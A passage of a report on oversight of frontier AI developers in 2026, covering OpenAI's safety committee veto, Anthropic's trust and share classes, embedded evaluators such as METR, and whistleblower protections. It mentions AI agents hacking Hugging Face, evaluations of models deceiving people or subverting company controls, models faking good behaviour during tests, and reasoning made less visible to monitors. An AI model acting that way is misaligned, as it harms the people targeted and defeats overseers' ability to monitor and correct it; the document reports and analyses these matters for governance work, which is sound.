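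The committee can therefore block one model without dismissing anyone. If the corporation ignored the committee, the foundation could replace the corporation's directors, or an attorney general could go to court.

OpenAI also cannot cancel these promises alone, because its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) ends only if both sides agree in writing. A San Francisco court settles disputes. Anthropic could cancel its promise to pause without any outsider's consent.

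The protection is weaker for the committee than for the foundation's control of the company. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to change the corporation's mission or give up its right to appoint directors. It must also give notice before any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum period. Notice gives the attorney general time to object, but stopping either kind of change could still require a lawsuit.

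Critics doubt that the foundation will use its powers. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the terms were stronger than earlier proposals, but worried that directors who sit on both boards would be swayed by the potential profits. California addresses this conflict through annual training in the directors' duties, which the corporation's own compliance officer provides with outside lawyers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

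### What the committee has done with its veto

Weissman's objection was hard to answer at the time. In late 2025, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, declined to say whether it had ever delayed a release, according to the news agency UNB. Kolter then testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to Not for Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, his testimony revealed that the committee had used its authority to delay releases.

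The campaign calls this limited evidence that the nonprofit is trying to do its job. The evidence is stronger if management resisted the delays, since a committee needs little power to order a delay that the company already wants. Outsiders learned of the delays through a lawsuit, which matters because they can't tell whether a committee has stopped intervening if it keeps its interventions secret.

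The committee's role in OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026 is unclear. It did not prevent the release of Astra on 3 September, but outsiders cannot tell from the release alone whether it had first insisted on stronger safeguards.

Six days later, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the foundation's board and the committee. He is an alignment researcher who helped develop a standard method for training chatbots from human feedback. His appointment gave the foundation a second director from outside the corporation's board, about seven weeks before the deadline.

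Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. These views could make him more willing to use a veto, because he expects few later chances. But he asked people to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify. This is good advice, because a respected critic on the board might reassure outsiders without changing what the company does.

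### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave its independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, power over directors rather than models. The trust has five seats for trustees, and Anthropic says it designed the arrangements to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The founders helped choose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. By 2026 it could elect and remove four of seven directors.

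The trust has been slow to fill seats. Two of the original trustees, including Christiano, had left by April 2024, and the trust then operated with three trustees for more than a year. One of its four seats on Anthropic's board became vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in early October, as the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. For about five months, the board therefore had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, although the trust was entitled to a majority. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

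Anthropic went public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the month before, divides its stock into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | Most matters, with up to 49.9% of the vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | The same matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
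| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

The co-founders' 50.1% also lets them elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the co-founders cannot agree, their share is voted in the same proportions as the public's. Their share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

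Anthropic argues that its co-founders are especially well suited to protect its mission, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Their votes prevent outside shareholders from electing a board that promises to spend less on safety. The company also says it needs some flexibility in case circumstances change. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the structure was a fascinating experiment but also a gamble on the trustees' character.

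The co-founders have a financial stake in the company. Each owns about 240 million shares, which would be worth roughly $21 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters expected. Each has pledged to give away 80%, but the rest would be worth about $4 billion.

AI Lab Watch, a site that tracked developers' safety practices, complained that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees joined them. He also sees the trust as a body for good governance more than for AI safety. Its four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

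If Mowshowitz is right about the votes, Anthropic has given a formal role to the same kind of coalition that defeated OpenAI's board. Altman won in 2023 through the support of his staff and a business partner, without any shareholder vote. The co-founders' share guards against pressure from public investors, which had little to do with that outcome. But leaders and staff united against the trust could probably defeat it anyway by threatening to leave, and a vote might at least keep them inside the company.

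Some parts of the structure also won't take effect until far in the future. For example, once the founders' share has gone, the board will switch to staggered three-year terms, which make the board harder to replace quickly. Christiano notes OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. If that is even roughly correct, the co-founders will probably still be there when the most important decisions arise.

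### A stop order with a rival three months behind

Suppose each company has a model ready, its independent body thinks releasing it would be too dangerous, and the chief executive replies that a careless rival is three months behind.

At OpenAI, the committee can order a halt, and the model stays unreleased during any dispute. The rule that directors must consider only the mission would not settle the dispute. It excludes the argument that a delay will cost investors money, but the chief executive can still argue that humanity will be worse off if the careless company gets there first. The foundation's directors might accept this and decide to narrow the committee's authority. They would have to notify California, and possibly face the state in court, while the lead shrank. The chief executive could also appeal to the staff, as in 2023, though employees would have less reason to resign over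 a three-month delay than over the loss of a popular leader.

At Anthropic, the trust would normally have to act through the board. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement for the board to decide on releases, so the directors might first have to establish that the decision was theirs. If the three directors chosen by shareholders sided with the chief executive against a halt, all four chosen by the trust would have to vote for one. If each of the four independently had an 80% chance of doing so, the chance of a majority would be 41%.

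The trust could replace a director who refused, but the last board seat it had to fill stayed empty for more than three months, which is longer than the rival's lag. Anthropic's directors are also allowed to weigh investors' returns against safety, while OpenAI's are not. Neither of Anthropic's remaining promises to delay would apply with a careless rival so close behind. One rule would give the trust a direct say if the decision rested heavily on marginal risk, but the board could amend it.

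Halting a release might also fail to prevent the most valuable use of the model. The company could still use it internally to speed up research on its successor, the use that most worries Christiano. OpenAI's committee oversees development as well as deployment, so it could try to restrict internal use too, but the memorandum mentions only halting releases. In both companies, the independent body would have to learn about internal use from the company's own staff unless it could send someone else to check.

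## Outside auditors and evaluators

An outside auditor can give a board, a regulator or the public a view of a company that is independent of its managers. Auditors rarely have the power to stop anything, but hiring one is still a commitment device, because a company that admits someone who is free to publish what they find exposes itself to embarrassment, or worse, if it breaks its word. Several of the promises described so far were weak because only the promiser's own staff could see a breach, and an auditor can fix this by giving an outsider the means to see it too.

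### Testing a model and auditing a company

Most outside work on AI safety has consisted of testing models. OpenAI has let independent groups examine early versions of its models since GPT-4. Before it released GPT-5, outsiders tested whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and hack computer systems. Such tests measure what a model can do, not whether the company then followed its policy.

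A tester of OpenAI's Astra model would ask whether it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems, while an auditor would ask whether OpenAI had specified safeguards for a Critical model before continuing development, as its framework requires. The auditor would have to rely on dated documents and what staff remember, because testing the model can't show when the safeguards were specified.

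Reviewing a company's safety argument falls between the two. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument, in its February 2026 Risk Report, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because its own tests and the model's record since release supported it. Testing the model would not have exposed the flaws in Anthropic's reasoning, which matter because the company may make similar mistakes about a dangerous model.

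### The steps of an audit

If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. If the two agree on a narrow scope, the report can be accurate but misleading. For example, an auditor who is only allowed to check that a company ran its tests will not mention that managers ignored the results.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what Anthropic had supplied for an earlier review: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This is generous access, but a reviewer who works from documents sees only what someone chose to provide, while an embedded evaluator can come across things nobody thought to mention.

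The auditor also needs a standard to compare the company with, such as the accounting rules that financial auditors use. xAI's numerical limit on lying would be easy to audit, but an auditor checking whether controls are "robust" must first decide what the word means, and the company can dispute the answer.

Most companies see a draft of the review, which lets them correct mistakes but also bargain over the wording. For the February review, METR published both its original assessment and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, with an appendix on how they differed, so readers could see what the discussion had changed.

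A contractual redaction right may let the company remove material from the report before publication. Some removals protect trade secrets or keep useful details from attackers, but the company could also use the right to hide an embarrassing fact. The usual remedy is to let the auditor disclose that the company removed something and whether the conclusions depended on it.

Somebody must have a duty to act on a bad finding. A regulator might impose a fine, or a board might hold back a model. If nobody has that duty, the company's only penalty is some damage to its reputation, the penalty that a short time horizon weakens most.

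### What happened when Gujarat changed its auditors' incentives

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

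Auditors needed a certificate, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose the certificate for filing a false report. A plant that filed no audit risked closure. But each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee, which averaged about 24,000 rupees. Proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so presumably many auditors skipped some of them.

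The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half of them at random and changed the rules in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and typically ten days after the visit.
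- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

These repeat readings, or back-checks, catch cheats more often than the 20% figure suggests. If each reading independently has a 20% chance of being repeated, and an auditor invents ten, the chance that the engineers will repeat at least one of them is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

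Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors were 80% less likely to make such false reports under the new rules. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not simply come from finding more honest auditors.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations under the new rules. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

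Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each, although the pay for accuracy seems to have helped by itself. They argue that the changes work best together, because a plant can bribe even a well-paid auditor if nobody back-checks the audits, and auditors still profit from a reputation for leniency unless an outsider assigns them. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

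The scheme ran for only two years, so auditors had less reason to behave well in order to stay in it. They still became more truthful under a system that checked their work within days and, in the second year, paid them according to the result. This fits the theory's prediction about how quick penalties affect people with short horizons.

### What would carry over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay a levy to a public agency, which would hire the auditors. Some AI evaluators avoid the problem by refusing fees, but they still depend on the companies for access. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR access to models and free tokens to run them. An evaluator who fears losing access has much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor who fears losing a fee. A central body would therefore have to allocate access as well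 as money, for example by guaranteeing each evaluator a fixed term of access that the company could not cut short.

Random assignment of auditors is harder in AI because only a few groups can assess a frontier developer, while Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. But even letting an outside body choose from a short list would stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor.

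Back-checks suit some AI questions better than others. A second team could rerun a random sample of the first team's tests or reread a sample of the same records. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites a similar point from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who thinks expert evaluators and repeatable tests matter alongside access. However, no instrument measures how much AI has accelerated a company's research, so two honest teams could disagree about it, and their disagreement would not prove that either had been lenient.

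The biggest difference is that Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could have a plant's electricity cut off. Without that threat, the plants would have had little reason to respond to more truthful audits.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic, and Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. The two companies have interpreted the phrase differently.

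Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the terms for a team of six from METR. The team has company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto these assessments, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but its evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish.

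In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four groups. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception.

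The fourth group, Goodfire, will study the models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but advising the company's researchers is different from checking the company on the public's behalf.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI |
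|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company's models, safety practices and risk management | Agreed questions for each group |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk teams | Selected models and records |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages them | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it has not pre-approved |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential or other non-public information |
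| What evaluators can say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affected the conclusions |

Under its terms, OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who take part and decides whether they get any extra access they request. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, thinks much of the danger comes from internal use. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

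*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors also include time to fix findings before publication. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to defend for a finding that the company broke its own policy, because publishing that wouldn't help attackers.

One strength of OpenAI's arrangement is that Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes there directly. That committee can halt a release, and it will now have a source of information other than the managers it oversees, even though the public may learn little about an internal model.

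Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees point out what evaluators are missing. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's contact for evaluators until his disputed dismissal, calls Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retract quietly.

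OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships and share what it learns. It also said assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models most relevant to its safety claims.

OpenAI has not yet kept the promise, though it still could, because Altman set no date. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The lack of standards does not explain the restrictions very well, because Anthropic faced the same difficulty and gave METR wider access a month earlier. Starting with a small pilot is still reasonable, and Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, though the two sides have not settled the details.

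Anthropic and OpenAI can each end their arrangements with outside evaluators. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. If Anthropic dismissed the METR team, METR could at least tell the public. OpenAI's pilots end after a few weeks or months, so OpenAI could let them lapse without dismissing anyone.

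### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gave METR a chance to compare the company's public and internal accounts. The comparison mattered because the policy's threshold for automated research depends on whether progress has doubled in speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. Publicly, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research by a large amount, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

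In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was technically consistent with the private estimate, so only someone who could read both versions would have noticed the problem.

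METR published a second, larger study on the same day, 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for just over eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. METR accepted free tokens but no payment.

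The study's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The published calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Scores on it have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure dropped to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

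A reader with only these figures might reasonably doubt that progress had doubled. METR saw more evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would worsen the race that the audit was examining. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it might not have settled the matter.

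Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this study, which began in August. In October, it announced much narrower redaction rights, limited to specific categories. METR's next reports will show how much the narrower terms change, especially whether Anthropic treats facts about its research methods as facts about its model architectures.

The study had an effect even though it was heavily redacted. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models. The timing suggests that METR's study contributed, though Anthropic may have been about to say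 so anyway. Meeting the threshold did not oblige the company to pause.

Mowshowitz suggests that Congress obtain the unredacted report. This would be a useful compromise if legislators could keep it confidential, because they could check the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

METR has also examined an accident at OpenAI. The company asked METR for an independent audit after its models hacked Hugging Face, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). METR investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. This is essential for understanding the attack, but a compliance audit would be needed to establish whether managers had followed their own policy beforehand.

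### How independent is METR?

The more a company redacts, the more readers have to trust the auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that people with such ties would fail the independence rules for accountants, who generally cannot audit someone they have lived with or dated. He also considers METR far too small for the job.

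METR's record is partial evidence of its independence. It rejected Anthropic's evidence in the February review and later criticised the wording of the August report, which an evaluator that mainly wanted to please the company would not have done. But neither finding delayed a release, and the November estimate even supported Amodei, who had argued in September that the industry should slow down because AI was increasingly building its own successors. METR's independence will be tested more severely when it finds something that would make Anthropic lose its lead.

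### Compulsory audits and who could carry them out

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, so companies won't be able to choose whether to be audited. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the state law, SB 315, as the first with this requirement. The law was signed in July 2026 and takes effect in 2027, and the audits start in 2028.

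SB 315 is stronger than any arrangement described above because a developer cannot cancel a legal duty by editing its policy. But its audits are slow, and an auditor may not examine a commitment broken in January 2027 until 2028 or later. Someone who thinks the decisive events have a 50% chance of arriving each year would give at least even odds that they come before that audit. Annual audits may still improve routine conduct, but OpenAI released Astra within four weeks of first warning that the model might be Critical, so an audit could easily come too late for the decision that matters most.

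Gujarat also required audits by certified auditors, with severe penalties on paper, but false reports were still common. The Illinois audit requirement will therefore be most useful if someone other than the developer chooses the auditors and rechecks a sample of their work.

An industry standards body could collect fees from AI companies, assign evaluators to them and pay for back-checks. Rubio-Licht cites a CNN report from September 2026 that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis's July proposal, which prompted the talks, was modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that can fine or expel American stockbrokers.

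But the stockbrokers' body is powerful because the law requires most brokers to join and a government agency supervises it. AI companies could leave a purely voluntary body as soon as it reached a verdict they disliked. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that OpenAI supports, would remove some of this freedom by making embedded evaluators compulsory. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that, without clearly assigned responsibilities, outside evaluation could become a "checkbox exercise".

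There are barely enough qualified people to carry out all these plans. The six companies that signed the White House accord are supposed to engage outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and giving each a team as large as METR's at Anthropic would take 36 people. METR is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how a model can fake good behaviour during a test but who hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially. Many people with that expertise already work for AI companies or could easily do so. They may also get lucrative offers that auditors of textile plants rarely do. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

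A large consultancy could supply staff more quickly, but it would have to teach many of them how AI evaluations go wrong, and it may want to sell other services to the same developers. The shortage of evaluators gives the existing ones some bargaining power. If METR stopped working with a company after a dispute, the company would have few equally credible replacements, and its critics would ask why METR had left.

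## Whistleblower channels and protections

Staff at a frontier developer understand its models, and some will notice if a promised test never happens. An outside evaluator may need weeks to learn what many employees already know. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger in their own organisation to someone who might be able to stop it. If employees can do this safely, a company that breaks its word has to worry that anyone who worked on the project could report it.

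### How the prospect of a report deters a breach

A penalty deters a company only if the company expects somebody to find out. In the earlier example with δ at 0.2, a developer would keep its promise only if breaking it brought an immediate loss of 1.5. If the chance of exposure is p, the loss has to be 1.5/p.

An employee has to notice the breach, dare to report it, find a channel, and reach a recipient who can act. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, the chance p that all four succeed is 0.7⁴, or 24%, and the loss has to be 6.2. Protection from retaliation comes too late to affect that report, but colleagues will see how the company treats the person who spoke, which affects whether they dare to report a later breach.

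Large projects are harder to hide because they have more witnesses. If 30 people know about a breach and each independently has a 3% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 60%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 1%, the figure drops to 26%.

Witnesses may also wait for one another to report. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this the volunteer's dilemma in 1985, a situation in which everyone wants somebody to act but would rather it were somebody else. Suppose reporting harms each witness a quarter as much as stopping the breach benefits them. In this model, if they all reason in the same way, the chance that nobody reports rises from about 6% with two witnesses to 24% with thirty. Reducing the harm to a tenth of the benefit lowers the figure for thirty witnesses to 9%.

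A short horizon affects employees as well as companies. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy within three years has less of a career to lose, and may think preventing an imminent catastrophe is worth almost any sacrifice. But a lawsuit does little to help that person, because late compensation loses value just as a late penalty does. A court order that restores the job within weeks may be worth more to them than a large award two years later.

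Companies seem to behave better after employees report them. Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness*, compared American companies whose employees had alleged financial wrongdoing with similar companies. The accused companies misreported less afterwards, and the difference lasted at least two years. Some of that difference may be due to the investigations that followed, but a company that expects a report to lead to an investigation has the same reason to avoid wrongdoing.

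### Who exposes corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for about 17% of detections, journalists and industry-specific regulators for about 13% each, auditors for 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for 7%. Auditors and the SEC were formally responsible for finding fraud, but employees had better information.

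In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee alleged that, after they came forward, the company fired them, pushed them into resigning or significantly changed their responsibilities. These employees' reports were serious enough to become major cases, so employees with weaker evidence could hardly expect better treatment.

American law lets people who expose fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, usually between 15% and 30%. This applies to much of health care because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were not available. Health care differs in other ways too, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that rewards matter.

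Whistleblower reward programs would be difficult to copy in AI. A dangerous training run may not cost the government any money, so there would be no recovered money to share with the whistleblower, and paying rewards from fines would require a law with large fines. An AI employee who reports may also risk losing millions of dollars in company stock.

### Where an employee can take a report

Reporting a problem to managers can be useful because they can fix it within hours and already know the company's secrets. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) found that companies whose staff made more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. The weakness is that the manager who receives a report may be responsible for the breach or may want to meet a deadline.

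Before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, employees had noticed a problem, had a channel for reporting it and dared to use it, but the recipients chose not to act. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a letter about this to Sam Altman from twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the hack that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. In late October, OpenAI announced that its new monitors, when run on a replay of the incident, had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead.

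A regulator has less reason than the company to protect the company's schedule. It can demand documents, impose penalties and keep what it learns confidential. But it usually needs a law to enforce and staff who understand the report, and its investigation may not finish before the company makes the decision in question.

Journalists can publish within days and do not need to show that anyone broke a law. They can also get things wrong, and nobody can take back a published secret. Employees usually have the least legal protection when they go to the press, although press coverage is what made OpenAI change its exit agreements.

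### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity (shares or similar rights they had already earned). The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed.

Judged by the five questions about commitment devices, this agreement bound former employees more tightly than most safety policies bind the companies that write them. Any public criticism would breach it, and OpenAI would see that at once. A former employee could lose most of their family's wealth, and only OpenAI could cancel the obligation. Altman later said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but the threat was enough as long as people believed that OpenAI might carry it out.

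Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. His refusal put nearly $2 million in equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Vox reported the terms of the agreement on 17 May. Altman apologised the next day, saying he had not known about the equity provision. Within about a week OpenAI was releasing former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. Vox also reported that Altman had signed company documents containing the provision, which made his denial harder to believe.

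The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about other OpenAI agreements, which allegedly required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. US financial rules already prohibited companies from obstructing reports to the SEC, but this does little to help an employee who believes the contract is enforceable.

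In April 2024, OpenAI had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a harmless brainstorming document shared with three outside researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* recounts that Aschenbrenner had earlier written a memo arguing that OpenAI protected its model weights and technical secrets poorly against espionage, and gave it to the board after a major security incident. Human resources then issued a formal warning for sharing the memo with the board. Before the dismissal, interviewers asked about Aschenbrenner's views on safety and the Superalignment team's loyalty to the company.

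OpenAI said that it did not dismiss Aschenbrenner because of the concerns he raised. Even if that is true, the warning is troubling. OpenAI's directors were supposed to oversee its managers, and they could hardly do so if employees got into trouble for sending them a memo about security.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to:

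- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop threatening people's equity for it
- create an anonymous way to report risks to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation
- let employees discuss risks publicly if they protect trade secrets
- refrain from retaliating against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

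The last request goes furthest, because it would excuse some deliberate leaks. The signatories limited it to cases where no adequate channel existed or the channel had not worked, which gives companies a reason to build one that works. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). But reports to the hotline still go to the company, and anonymity is hard to preserve when only a few people know about a problem.

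### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff on 1 October 2026: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's audit of it. Wang was a program manager.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's later account of what led to the firings. In early September, The Information published an article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, which reportedly improved performance while making the model's reasoning less visible to humans. OpenAI suspected a leak, and its security team called in the three researchers, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team suspected them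 of giving design details to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and found that some of their chats with him used disappearing messages.

OpenAI said publicly that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and committed a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company denied dismissing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, and did not link the decision to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

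The researchers replied in a joint letter on 8 October that they had not leaked concerns about Astra to The Information and had stayed within their jobs when dealing with outsiders. They also gave separate accounts of what OpenAI had told them:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
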